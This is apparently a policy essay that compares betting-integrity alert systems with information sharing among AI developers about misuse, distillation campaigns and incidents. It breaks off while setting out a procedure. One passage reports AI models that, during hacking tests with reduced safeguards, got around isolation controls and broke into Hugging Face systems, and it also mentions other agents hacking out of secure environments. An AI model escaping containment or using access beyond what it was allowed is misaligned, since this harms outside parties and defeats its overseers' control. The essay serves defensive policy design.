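# Sharing misuse and incident alerts among AI developers: lessons from sports-betting integrity monitoring

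## How betting monitors work and why AI developers might copy them

Match-fixing is the rigging of all or part of a sports contest, usually so that someone can bet on a result they already know. Betting companies compete for the same customers, but for about twenty years many of them have warned one another, sports bodies and regulators when the betting on an event looks corrupt. AI developers, the companies that train AI models and offer them to users, have a similar problem. Someone who wants to do harm with a model can spread the work over several developers, and each developer sees only its own part. Some developers have started to share warnings too. The betting arrangement is older and larger, and parts of its record are public, so someone designing a system for AI developers can check which parts of the arrangement would work for them.

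### A fixed match, as each operator sees it

Suppose a fixer pays a tennis player to lose the second set, and accomplices bet on that result. If they bet all the money with one operator (a licensed company that takes bets), its staff will probably notice a large sum on an obscure match, all of it on one side. So the accomplices split the money among several operators and use accounts in other people's names. Each operator then sees only a few modest bets instead of the total.

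*Decision on Liability and Sanction* (Mill, 2025), a ruling on a French player, describes a real ring that worked this way. Grigor Sargsyan ran it from Belgium, bribing players to lose particular points, games, sets or whole matches. The ring typically bet only €20 to €25 at a time and could draw on up to 1,671 front men and accounts in various countries. It kept bets small to avoid suspicion, because a suspicious operator can cancel bets, as one did in one of the five matches before Mill. Belgian investigators tied more than 181 professional players to the network and found 375 matches with significant signs of manipulation. An expert working for them estimated the possible profit at up to €349,000 a day.

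A second tennis case shows how little evidence any one operator may have. Parker (2023) heard charges against the Romanian player Petru-Alexandru Luncanu, one of them about a singles match in Qatar in December 2021. Eight suspect accounts had bet on the match through four operators, which held one, two, three and two of the accounts. The operator with one account knew only that a new customer had made an oddly specific bet. At another, three accounts placed 36 bets between them, all of which won and none of which was in Luncanu's favour. Together, the bets across the four operators overlapped heavily and matched the scorecard, and Parker concluded that the only reasonable inference was a fix. Parker also accepted an investigator's view that fixers often open new accounts for a particular match, because operators look at a customer's betting history and a new account has none.

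The same ruling also shows the limits of such evidence. Parker agreed that the bettors on two other matches were probably coordinating, but dismissed those charges because too little evidence linked Luncanu to the bettors. Luncanu received a five-year ban on the remaining charges, although there was no evidence that anyone had paid him.

Betting monitors distinguish unusual activity from suspicious activity. Unusual activity is a pattern that departs from what an operator expects and has not yet been explained. It becomes suspicious when a review finds no innocent explanation and the pattern points to wrongdoing. Innocent explanations are common. *What is a betting alert* (2021), from the International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), lists badly set odds, well-informed betting, tired or unfit players and playing conditions among them. An alert is a report sent to the other members of a monitoring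 scheme or to an authority. Corroboration means that a second member has checked its own books and independently found the same activity.

### Who monitors, and who reports to whom

An integrity monitor is a body that collects operators' reports of odd betting, reviews them and passes on the suspicious ones. The several kinds of monitor differ mostly in who owns them.

The operators have their own association, the International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), which six of them founded in 2005. It was first called the European Sports Security Association and then ESSA, its name when one of the operators in the Luncanu case sent it a warning in 2017. IBIA is a not-for-profit body funded by its members, with an operationally independent secretariat, and it now has more than 90 member operators, which run more than 200 betting brands. A member that sees something odd alerts the other members,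 IBIA's analysts review the case, and IBIA reports what it judges suspicious to sports bodies, regulators and police. IBIA does not investigate anyone, so its *Members Code of Conduct* tells members not to inform customers that a payout is on hold pending an IBIA investigation.

Commercial firms do similar work for clients. Sportradar, a sports data company, follows the odds at more than 600 bookmakers, gets account-level data on stakes from hundreds of them, and takes reports from operators. According to Sportradar's *Anti-Match-Fixing Detection*, the company provides its detection system free of charge to sports federations and leagues, and its analysts report concerns to these partners. FIFA, world football's governing body, is one of them, and its *Betting fraud detection system* describes how findings are then passed on through the six continental confederations. The American firm IC360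 works for more than 125 betting and fantasy-sports operators and for all seven major US professional leagues. When an alert comes up, IC360 surveys operators and sends a combined report to the league concerned and, where appropriate, to regulators and police.

Scott Sadin, co-chief executive of IC360, told a US Senate subcommittee that no single league, operator, regulator or supplier can deal with the problem alone (*Written Statement of Scott Sadin*, 2026). IC360 sells coordination, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the Qatar match supports it fairly directly, since one suspect account was at one operator and seven more were elsewhere.

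State lotteries that take sports bets have their own network, United Lotteries for Integrity in Sports (ULIS), which was called the Global Lottery Monitoring System until 2022, according to Focus Gaming News. The World Lottery Association's *A year of consolidation and expansion* describes ULIS as a non-profit association with 59 members, including some public authorities, police bodies and sports organisations. ULIS sends alerts to the member lotteries that offer sports betting, and it shares risk assessments with FIFA and with UEFA, the European football body. Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, has registered IBIA, ULIS and a commercial firm, so a jurisdiction can use more than one model.

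Sports bodies' own units receive alerts. The men's and women's tennis tours, World Tennis and the Grand Slam tournaments set up the International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA) in 2021, according to ITIA's *Who we are*. It takes alerts from individual operators, data companies, regulators and IBIA. Unlike IBIA, it also investigates. Its staff interview players, ask for their phones and bring charges. Some regulators also have units, such as the one at Britain's Gambling Commission, which takes reports from the betting industry, sports bodies and the public.

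Noticing suspicious betting, reviewing it and punishing those responsible are mostly jobs for different organisations. A betting operator can raise an alert on thin evidence partly because the alert does not decide anyone's guilt.

### What an AI developer sees, and what it can do alone

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see what users type and what the model returns, along with their account details, payment records, visit times and network addresses. How much of this it keeps depends on its privacy terms. The developer sees less when another company builds a product on the model, because thousands of users may appear as a single business customer. When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own machines, the developer sees none of this information.

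Within those limits, developers police their own services. They run classifiers, automatic filters that score conversations for signs of misuse such as fraud or weapons work. Staff review some of the flagged conversations and close accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, also publish threat reports about campaigns they have shut down. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the AI governance research group GovAI, covers monitoring and access control along with three other current practices: filtering the training data, further training of the finished model, and testing before release.

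This produces a stream of misuse signals, meaning information suggesting that a user or group is using a model to cause harm or is breaking the developer's terms. A ban closes an account at one company, but the person behind it can sign up with a rival the same afternoon. The rival's staff see a new customer with no history, as did the operator with the one new account in the Qatar match. A published threat report may help the rival eventually, but it comes out after the event and usually leaves out the details needed to recognise a particular person. A more careful user can split a task before any ban, giving one harmless-looking piece to each of several models, as the Sargsyan ring did with its bets. This argument is based on how accounts work, and does not show how many people do either of these things.

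Better identity checks would help somewhat. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for wider "know your customer" measures, in which a company checks its customers' identities as thoroughly as the risk warrants, and for international cooperation against serious misuse. The two proposals depend on each other, because a rival developer that has verified a new customer's name still has no reason to look more closely at that customer unless someone passes on a warning.

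The main existing channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023. Its member firms agreed in March 2025 to share certain safety information (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*), and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted the sharing. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum calls the first year's results promising and says the exchange led to concrete security improvements at member firms, but it gives no figures.

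Similar initiatives may soon operate alongside the Forum. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Muncaster (2026) reported that the Open Secure AI Alliance plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange. A month earlier, in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argued for an AI threat fusion center. "Fusion center" is the American term for an office that pools intelligence from several bodies.

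### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum argues that mixing up information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, as people often do, produces schemes that do none of them well, and this seems right.

Sports betting has rough counterparts to information sharing, incident reporting and incident response in AI. Information sharing is the continuing, mostly voluntary exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, and sometimes with researchers, governments and civil society. It doesn't need an incident to trigger it. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred, and a law or an order usually requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it, which is mostly done by the affected developer's own staff.

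| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time | After a qualifying event, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | From the company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing harm |
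| Nearest betting practice | An operator's alert to other IBIA members | An operator's report to its gambling regulator | Suspending the betting market, freezing suspicious winnings |

An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, whether or not anyone misused it. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) dates one such incident to July 2026, when OpenAI's own models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. No user had misused the models, so a classifier watching customers would not have produced a signal. A developer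 can also have a misuse signal without an incident, as when a user asks for help with a poison and the model refuses.

The Hugging Face case also shows the difference between response, reporting and sharing. Response is shutting the models down and repairing the systems. Reporting is notifying a government body. Sharing is explaining to other developers how the models got out, so that they can check their own test environments. Other developers had reason to want that explanation, as Hiscott and colleagues note that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

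Sources disagree somewhat about who does the reporting. Under the Forum's definition, a reporting entity, typically a company, notifies an authority. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts users, victims of harm and anyone else who knows of an incident as possible sources of reports. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, but such rules would apply to its member companies, and it wants narrow definitions written with their input. It argues, reasonably, that vague rules make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, although it has an interest in the outcome.

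The Forum also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. IBIA imposes such a duty deliberately. Members must immediately report potentially fraudulent activity on their markets to the relevant authority, yet more than 90 operators have joined. These operators, however, are normally reporting fraud against themselves. A developer that reports a misbehaving customer is in a somewhat similar position, but one that reports an incident like the one at Hugging Face is reporting its own failure, and the Forum's worry looks much stronger in that case.

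### Which parts might carry over

Betting is worth studying because a fixer with eight accounts resembles a banned user with a new one. But several other features of betting have no obvious equivalent among AI developers, so anyone designing an alert system has to check whether each practice they borrow depends on those features.

The most important difference is that betting operators have a public event in common, the match. Every operator that offers bets on it lists the same two players and start time, so when one raises an alert, the others know which match to check. Two AI developers dealing with the same malicious user have no such event in common. They would need to compare something else, such as an account detail, a technique or a recognisable string of requests, and much of that is personal or commercially sensitive.

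A match also produces a public result within hours, so anyone can see whether the suspicious bets won. But an AI developer that bans a user for apparent weapons research may never learn whether it stopped an attack or banned a harmless chemistry student.

The financial incentives also differ. A betting operator pays out on winning bets, so it loses money when it misses a fix. An AI developer that misses a fraudster may keep collecting the subscription fee while strangers bear most of the loss, though the risk of scandal and legal trouble gives it some reason to care. Tennis also has an agency that can act on a good alert by banning the player. For AI misuse that falls short of a crime, the strongest penalty is often a closed account at a single company, which leaves the user free to try another.

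Incidents that don't involve misuse by a user are even less like the cases betting monitors handle, because the monitors watch for people cheating the operators, not for failures in the operators' own systems. For these incidents, the Forum looks to aviation and nuclear energy, which are probably better guides.

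## Deciding which signals to pool

A betting operator can warn its competitors by naming a match, but an AI developer has to send something from its own records, which are full of customers' private information and the developer's secrets. Sending everything would break the developer's promises to its customers and give other developers a large amount of material they couldn't use.

A signal is worth pooling if the same actor appears at several developers and no developer can judge the case properly from its own records. The Qatar tennis match met this test, since eight accounts at four operators looked like a fix only when someone compared the bets. Pooling is unnecessary when a user asks one chatbot for help with an obvious fraud and never goes anywhere else, because the developer can close the account on its own.

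Developers can hold unequal evidence about the same person. One may be certain about a user who looks like an ordinary new customer to another. The test should still count that signal, because the second developer needs help even if the first doesn't.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The best evidence that wrongdoers target more than one developer comes from distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission, by opening many accounts and collecting the answers.

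Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distillation, which here means training their own models on the outputs of its model Claude. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Much of the traffic came through proxy services, which resell access to models that the buyer can't get directly. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

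Anthropic described a later, larger case in a June letter to two US senators. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer using Claude at work could easily reach. Some accounts may have been much busier, but the average shows why spreading the work across many accounts helps the copier, much as €20 bets helped the Sargsyan ring.

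These figures come from one developer. There is a fair amount of evidence that the same actors also went to other developers, but it is less detailed. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. This is close to what betting monitors mean by corroboration, although Anthropic doesn't name the partners or say which campaigns they confirmed. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI, in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, accused DeepSeek of free-riding on OpenAI "and other U.S. frontier labs". The memo also suggests that OpenAI's own blocking had not ended the problem, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

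Three US security agencies went further in a joint advisory in September. They allege that DeepSeek drew on four versions of Claude, two of Google's Gemini, five of ChatGPT and one of xAI's Grok, and that Moonshot drew on 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that when a developer blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and the six companies named did not respond to requests for comment.

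All of this evidence comes from companies that say they were harmed and from a government that sees China as a competitor. No tribunal has tested it, as Mill and Parker tested the tennis evidence, and the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own data. Still, the accounts agree on the main point, and a company that wanted training data would probably take it from more than one source.

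It is less clear that developers needed each other to recognise the campaigns, since partners' evidence helped in only some cases. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request. It matched metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against that company's public product plans.

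Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that Google detected without needing outside help. It used more than 100,000 prompts that seemed meant to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and Google's systems recognised the attack in real time. Pooling would probably have been most useful for alerting developers that had not yet noticed anything and for measuring the whole campaign.

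### Other misuse that crosses developers

For fraud, hacking and propaganda, the evidence consists of individual cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) contains the clearest one. In 2024 OpenAI shut down a covert influence operation that it called "A2Z". In 2025 Anthropic published an account of an influence operation on Claude, and OpenAI used the published details to link it to the same actor. With a private channel, the two companies might plausibly have made the link sooner.

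The same OpenAI report describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. A third group, working in Chinese, used ChatGPT to write phishing emails. The group also researched what it could automate with DeepSeek's model, although OpenAI could not confirm that it automated anything that way. An exchange limited to American developers would not have covered any work the group did with DeepSeek. Google mentions a Chinese group that used Gemini "and other AI tools" to compile information on particular people, including targets in Pakistan.

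Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's cases as mostly a division of labour, in which adversaries used ChatGPT for planning and other models to carry out the plan. If this is common, each developer will often hold a different kind of evidence. A betting operator that receives an alert checks its books for more bets on the same outcome, but the developer of a video model would have to recognise that a request was part of a plan it never saw.

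Nobody has published how often misuse involves several AI models. OpenAI says that it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, and that it increasingly saw signs of several models in use, but it does not say what share of the networks showed these signs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases are the most notable ones and are not typical.

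These cases do show clearly that one developer often can't judge what it sees. OpenAI puts a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or modify some code could be innocent or part of an attack. Its models refused plainly malicious requests from a group of Russian-speaking malware writers, who then asked for separate pieces of code that were harmless in themselves. So distillation offers strong evidence that the same actors appear at several developers and weaker evidence that developers need each other's help to judge them, while for other misuse roughly the reverse is true.

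### Six kinds of signal, from least to most sensitive

An attack technique is a way of getting a model to do something its developer tried to prevent. A description of one need not identify any user, and it can help another developer even if the original attacker never uses that developer's models, because other people can copy the method. It stays useful until every member has fixed the weakness, which could take months. Sharing it shows competitors where the sender's safeguards failed, and a leak would teach attackers the method. Members therefore need tight control over who reads these reports, but they have little reason to withhold them from each other.

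**Behaviour patterns** are the volume, timing, repetition and choice of subjects that a developer can see in a campaign. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. OpenAI found a Korean-language group with many accounts active in the same narrow time windows, each apparently working on one task. A single prompt in such a campaign can look harmless, and the pattern appears only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times.

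Patterns stay useful for a while, but users change their habits once they know what gives them away. After months of online discussion about long dashes as a mark of AI writing, one scam network asked ChatGPT to leave them out. A competitor that receives a pattern can learn what the sender's detectors look for and which abilities of the sender's model other companies most want to copy. Anthropic evidently thought it safe to reveal which abilities were targeted, since it published that the three campaigns had focused on reasoning, tool use and coding. Governments may contribute patterns too. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, said the administration planned to tell AI companies about the tactics of distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

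**Network and payment indicators** include internet addresses, domain names and payment details. They are the first signals on the list that let a second developer search its own records for a particular actor, so they partly serve the same purpose as the name of a match in betting. Many of them soon become out of date. A user can change an internet address in minutes, though a new payment card takes more effort. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that sent its victims to disposable servers and whose AI agents kept rebuilding its malware until security products stopped detecting it. Anyone who shares a technical indicator should therefore give it an expiry date.

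Innocent people also use the same addresses. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a propaganda network, probably based in China, that reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Many ordinary customers may share a VPN's address, and the proxy network that Anthropic found also carried unrelated requests. A matching address therefore justifies reviewing an account but is weak grounds for closing it. Competitors learn almost nothing about the sender's technology from these indicators, but an address on a company's own network can reveal that the company is the sender's customer.

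**Hashed prompts.** A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can simply run the calculation backwards. Two developers could compare hashes to learn that they had both received a certain prompt, without showing each other the text. But changing one character produces a completely different hash, so exact hashes would miss most of the prompt variations that Anthropic's copiers sent, unless the developers hashed only the part that stayed the same. A method that catches near-copies reveals more about the text.

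Hashing also does little to hide short or common prompts. A competitor can hash millions of likely prompts, see which ones match, and learn what the sender's customers ask for. Hashing is probably most useful for long, distinctive templates that a campaign reuses, but the hash stops matching once someone rewrites the template. The Forum's public descriptions of its exchange don't mention hashed prompts.

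**Account identities.** Genuine names, email addresses, phone numbers and identity documents give the strongest matches. In the Chinese phishing case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. This helped OpenAI connect the account to a group that outside security companies were already tracking. The useful life of these signals can range from a few days for a throwaway email address to years for a legal name.

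Careful wrongdoers, however, give false details, and some use other people's accounts. In one of Anthropic's September cases, criminals stole a company's API key, the password that lets its software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack others. An alert naming the account's owner would have wrongly implicated the victim. Sharing a list of account identities would also reveal some of a developer's customers to its competitors, so members should compare identities without exchanging lists. The data-sharing agreement should specify how.

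Mistakes also do more harm here. The September advisory suggests that developers quietly give suspected distillers altered answers, and The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers with no way to know. If several developers acted on the same mistaken identification, switching between them would not help the customer.

**Conversation text**, the full exchange between a user and a model, is the best evidence of what the user wanted, and often the only evidence that can settle an ambiguous case. It remains useful as evidence over time, but it is of little help in finding the next attempt, which will use different words. It may contain medical details, legal problems or an employer's confidential source code. It also contains the model's answers, which distillers collect to train copies of the model, so developers that pooled large amounts of text to stop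 copying would be giving each other the material to do it.

Following the order of the list, members can begin by circulating techniques and patterns routinely. They can add network and payment indicators, with expiry dates, once a developer has reviewed a case. They should compare identities only when other evidence already suggests a match. The developer that holds the conversation text should keep it and give the others a written summary. This approach will miss some people whom a fuller exchange would catch, especially those who work alone and change their methods. It is still better to start narrow, because a developer can't take back a customer's conversation after sending it to a competitor, and members can share more once they have seen the system work.

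### What the Forum's members have agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 is closer to the top of this list than the bottom. It covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning, such as a way round its safeguards or tampering with its training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models (the most advanced ones) or to manipulate them. The examples include potential threat actors, methods of attack and technical indicators.
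- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or a model acting on its own.

The agreement defines threats narrowly, as threats to a model, but many of the people in the developers' threat reports were using a model against somebody else. The agreement also concentrates on national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and advanced cyberattacks. A romance scam run using two chatbots seems to fall outside it, and so might the A2Z influence operation, the best public example of one actor moving between OpenAI and Anthropic.

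Distillation fits better, since the copiers used fraudulent accounts to get access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information through the Forum to detect it, according to Bloomberg's sources in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that he would like clearer guidance on what competition law allows the companies to say about distillation (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

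The Frontier Model Forum's agreement limits recipients to nine uses of the information, all tied to safety and security, including threat detection, safety research and testing models. Another is "threat actor profiling", so the agreement clearly allows members to share some information about particular actors. Limiting use matters for any signal a competitor could learn from, but it works only if members can detect violations.

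Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, gives some of those details. It reports that members have shared information in all three categories, and it mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could help either a legitimate scientist or an attacker.

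Nearly all of these examples are about techniques and defences. The update doesn't say whether members have exchanged email addresses, payment details or other information that identifies individual users. "Potential threat actors" could mean a named person, or only a known hacking group. It also doesn't say how many alerts members have sent, or whether any developer has found and closed an account because of one. The Forum may have good reasons for keeping this private, but a designer can't treat the agreement as proof that developers are able to pool user-level signals.

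Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, and OpenAI reports giving indicators from several cases to industry partners. Neither company says how much of this sharing goes through the Forum.

### How AI misuse differs from a fixed match

Distillation resembles match-fixing more closely than other misuse does, so the table gives it a column of its own.

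| | Match-fixing | Distillation | Other AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses money? | Mainly the operator that pays out on the bets | The developer | Mostly people outside the company, such as fraud victims |
| Is the event public? | Yes, a scheduled match | No, though the copied model may be released later | Usually not, unless the harm comes to light |
| Is the truth ever settled? | The result is known within hours, and a tribunal sometimes rules on the fix | Sometimes in part, when a new model's release fits the campaign | Rarely |
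| How many users must staff watch? | Those who bet on one match | All of them, for groups that may run to 25,000 accounts | All of them, for perhaps one person |
| Is the content private? | Less so: a bet is a sum, a choice and a time | Mostly manufactured tasks, sometimes mixed with real customers' requests | Often very |

A betting monitor can ask every member about a match without naming a customer. AI developers have no equivalent public event to ask about, and this matters most when choosing which signals to pool, because the best substitutes, such as identities and payment details, are also among the most sensitive. A developer that asks other members about a customer discloses something about that customer even if none of them finds anything.

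Privacy is a good reason to keep review inside each developer. Staff who already have access to a conversation can read it and report their conclusion. The other members have to trust a judgement they can't check, so the developer should at least state in the alert what kind of evidence supports it.

Because suspected misuse is so rarely confirmed or ruled out, members will also struggle to learn which signals are useful. They would need a substitute for the match result, for instance a record of what each recipient found when it searched its own accounts. The number of users matters mainly for setting thresholds, since rare offenders are hard to identify among many users. Developers also have to avoid making their products tiresome for everyone else, a trade-off that Toner (2026) described to the US Senate when she said the leading companies' monitoring had had "mixed success".

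Who loses money affects which signals developers will send. US officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). Developers therefore have much the same motive to share signals about distillation as betting operators have in their own scheme, so distillation is a sensible place to start.

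But a system built around distillation could end up protecting little besides the developers' revenue. Google says distillation mainly puts developers and service providers at risk, and typically not average users. Anthropic and Meserole reply that a copied model can have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. That is plausible, although both speak for the industry that loses revenue to copying. A designer can address this concern by labelling every signal as commercial copying or danger to the public, and publishing the number of each. Outsiders could then at least see whether nearly all the signals were about copying.

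## Running an alert from first report to referral

Once members have agreed what to share, they need a routine for sharing it, including who answers each alert and who decides when it is over. IBIA sets out its routine in its members' code of conduct, and regulators in Ontario and several American states require similar steps.

### IBIA's procedure

An alert normally starts with a member's own staff. IBIA expects members to monitor all bets in real time, whether placed online, by phone or in a shop. When staff find activity they can't explain, they raise an alert on IBIA's platform. All other members get a notification and must answer quickly and in detail, stating whether they saw anything similar. The code doesn't define "quickly" in hours.

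Each member must name at least four people who can raise and receive alerts, all from the trading team, the integrity or security team, or an equivalent. Including traders is sensible because they set the odds and can often tell whether the company just got a price wrong. Naming four people also makes it more likely that someone will be at work when an alert arrives on a Sunday night.

IBIA's Betting Integrity Officer then looks for an innocent explanation. The two mentioned in the code are information that was already public and a mistake in the odds. The officer can ask members how much customers staked and what kind of accounts they used, and a member can send commercially sensitive details to IBIA alone. IBIA confirms a pattern as suspicious only after these enquiries.

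IBIA then reports the case to the sport's governing body or a gambling regulator, and tells all members why it judged the alert suspicious and what action it took. Some members will have frozen winnings by this point and need to know when they can stop holding the money, so IBIA also gets updates from the investigators on their behalf.

IBIA says around 40% of cases now start outside the membership, triggered by sports bodies, regulators and other partners. It reported 67 suspicious alerts in the third quarter of 2026, or about five a week. Members presumably raise more than that, since the officer's review should clear some, but the volume still looks small enough for people to read every case.

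IBIA tracks the speed and quality of replies and shares the response rates with all members every quarter. It directly contacts any member that does badly, and the board can suspend or exclude a member that fails to answer in time and in detail. The same penalties apply to a member that tips off a suspect, or that bets with another company on an event in an alert. The betting rule is necessary because a member could profit from knowing that a match may be fixed.

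### A real alert by the clock

An American case shows that an alert can have an effect long before the facts are established. According to the Miami Herald's *ESPN report sheds light on unusual betting activity surrounding Heat’s Terry Rozier*, a bettor in Biloxi, Mississippi, placed 30 bets on March 23, 2023, all of them that the basketball player Terry Rozier would fall short of set statistics in that night's game. The bettor started at 9:37 a.m. at a self-service kiosk, before the betting counter had opened, and staked $13,759 in total.

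At 2:24 p.m. US Integrity, a monitoring firm, sent a nationwide alert. Within an hour, most of the prominent sportsbooks stopped taking bets on Rozier's statistics. NBC Sports reported that at least six sportsbooks in several states had detected suspicious betting on Rozier that day. Rozier left the game after about ten minutes with a foot problem, and all 30 bets won.

The alert stopped further bets on the first afternoon, although nobody knew then whether the suspicion was right. The Biloxi sportsbook first refused to pay and asked the state gaming commission to let it void the bets. On April 12 it told the commission that it was paying after all. The NBA investigated and found no violation of its rules, but Fortune (2025) reported that federal investigators pointed to the same game when they announced a sports-betting case in October 2025. A monitor should therefore be able to reopen a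 case that it has closed.

### What regulators require

Ontario and Indiana both distinguish unusual from suspicious activity in their rules. Ontario's regulator, AGCO, defines betting as unusual if it deviates, "including statistically", from what customers otherwise do and what an operator or monitor reasonably expects. Under the looser *Definitions* in the Indiana Administrative Code, the operator decides whether abnormal betting is a potential warning sign. In both places, unusual betting is suspicious only if it also points to wrongdoing.

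Each stage triggers different duties. The Indiana Administrative Code's *Sports wagering integrity; confidential information* requires monitors to send every report of unusual activity to all their member operators, each of which must review it and tell the monitor whether it has seen similar activity. The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Unusual and Suspicious Wagering Activity* imposes nearly identical duties. The Pennsylvania Code's *Integrity monitoring* requires operators themselves to inform each other and the state's gaming board. Under the Mississippi Administrative Code's *Sports Integrity*, the regulator decides whether to pass an alert on. The table gives the four states' rules as of late 2024, alongside Ontario's.

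| | Who circulates the report | Must other operators reply? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana and Louisiana | The monitor, to all its members | Yes | None for unusual activity; immediate notice once it is suspicious |
| Ontario | The monitor, to all its members | Yes | "Promptly" for unusual activity; immediate notice once it is suspicious |
| Pennsylvania | The operator, to other operators and the regulator | The rule doesn't say so | Five days to file with the regulator; immediate notice if urgent |
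| Mississippi | The regulator, if it finds the threat credible | Yes | 12 hours to file, 12 hours to reply |

Mississippi's limits are the only ones set in hours, and even they could be too slow. If an operator had taken the full 12 hours to report the first Rozier bet, and a second operator had taken another 12 to answer, the reply would have arrived the next morning, after the game.

Indiana also requires monitors to warn each other. An operator may report to only one monitor, so the evidence about a single fix can be split between monitors. Once a monitor finds activity suspicious, it must immediately notify all other monitors, which must pass the warning to their own members. Ontario's version requires notice to the monitors and other bodies with which a monitor has an information-sharing relationship.

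In Indiana, Louisiana and Ontario, a monitor shares merely unusual activity only with its own members and has to tell other monitors only when the activity becomes suspicious. But another monitor's members may hold the evidence that it is suspicious. AI developers could soon have the same problem, because the Open Secure AI Alliance plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange that would run alongside the Frontier Model Forum's exchange. It would be better for such bodies to share unexplained cases with each other too, at least the serious ones.

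### Why "no" is a useful reply

Operators must reply even if they saw nothing, and these negative replies help the monitor choose between explanations. If one operator posts the wrong odds, bettors will rush to that operator and the others will probably see nothing. If news breaks that a player is injured, most operators will see the same rush. Heavy betting at three operators out of thirty, all with similar odds, fits neither explanation very well.

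A surge of odd requests at one AI developer might come from a fault in its own product. If every developer gets the same requests, they might instead follow a popular post about a new trick. The coordinator can tell these cases apart only if members that found nothing also reply.

A "no" is more informative when the search was more likely to find the group. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a group is also using a particular developer's model. If that developer's search would find the group 80% of the time, a "no" lowers the chance to about 17%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%. A member should therefore state what it searched and how far back, and a member that couldn't search should be able to say so instead of replying "no".

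### A version for AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum's published accounts of its exchange describe what members may share and how they may use it, but they don't describe a duty to reply, so developers would have to add one. There is some demand for this work. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked better sharing of threats and incidents as the second most important priority in AI security, and response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness.

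The procedure below borrows from the betting rules where it can. It needs three roles:

- **The reporter** is a reviewer at the developer that first sees the activity. The reporter looks for innocent explanations before filing.
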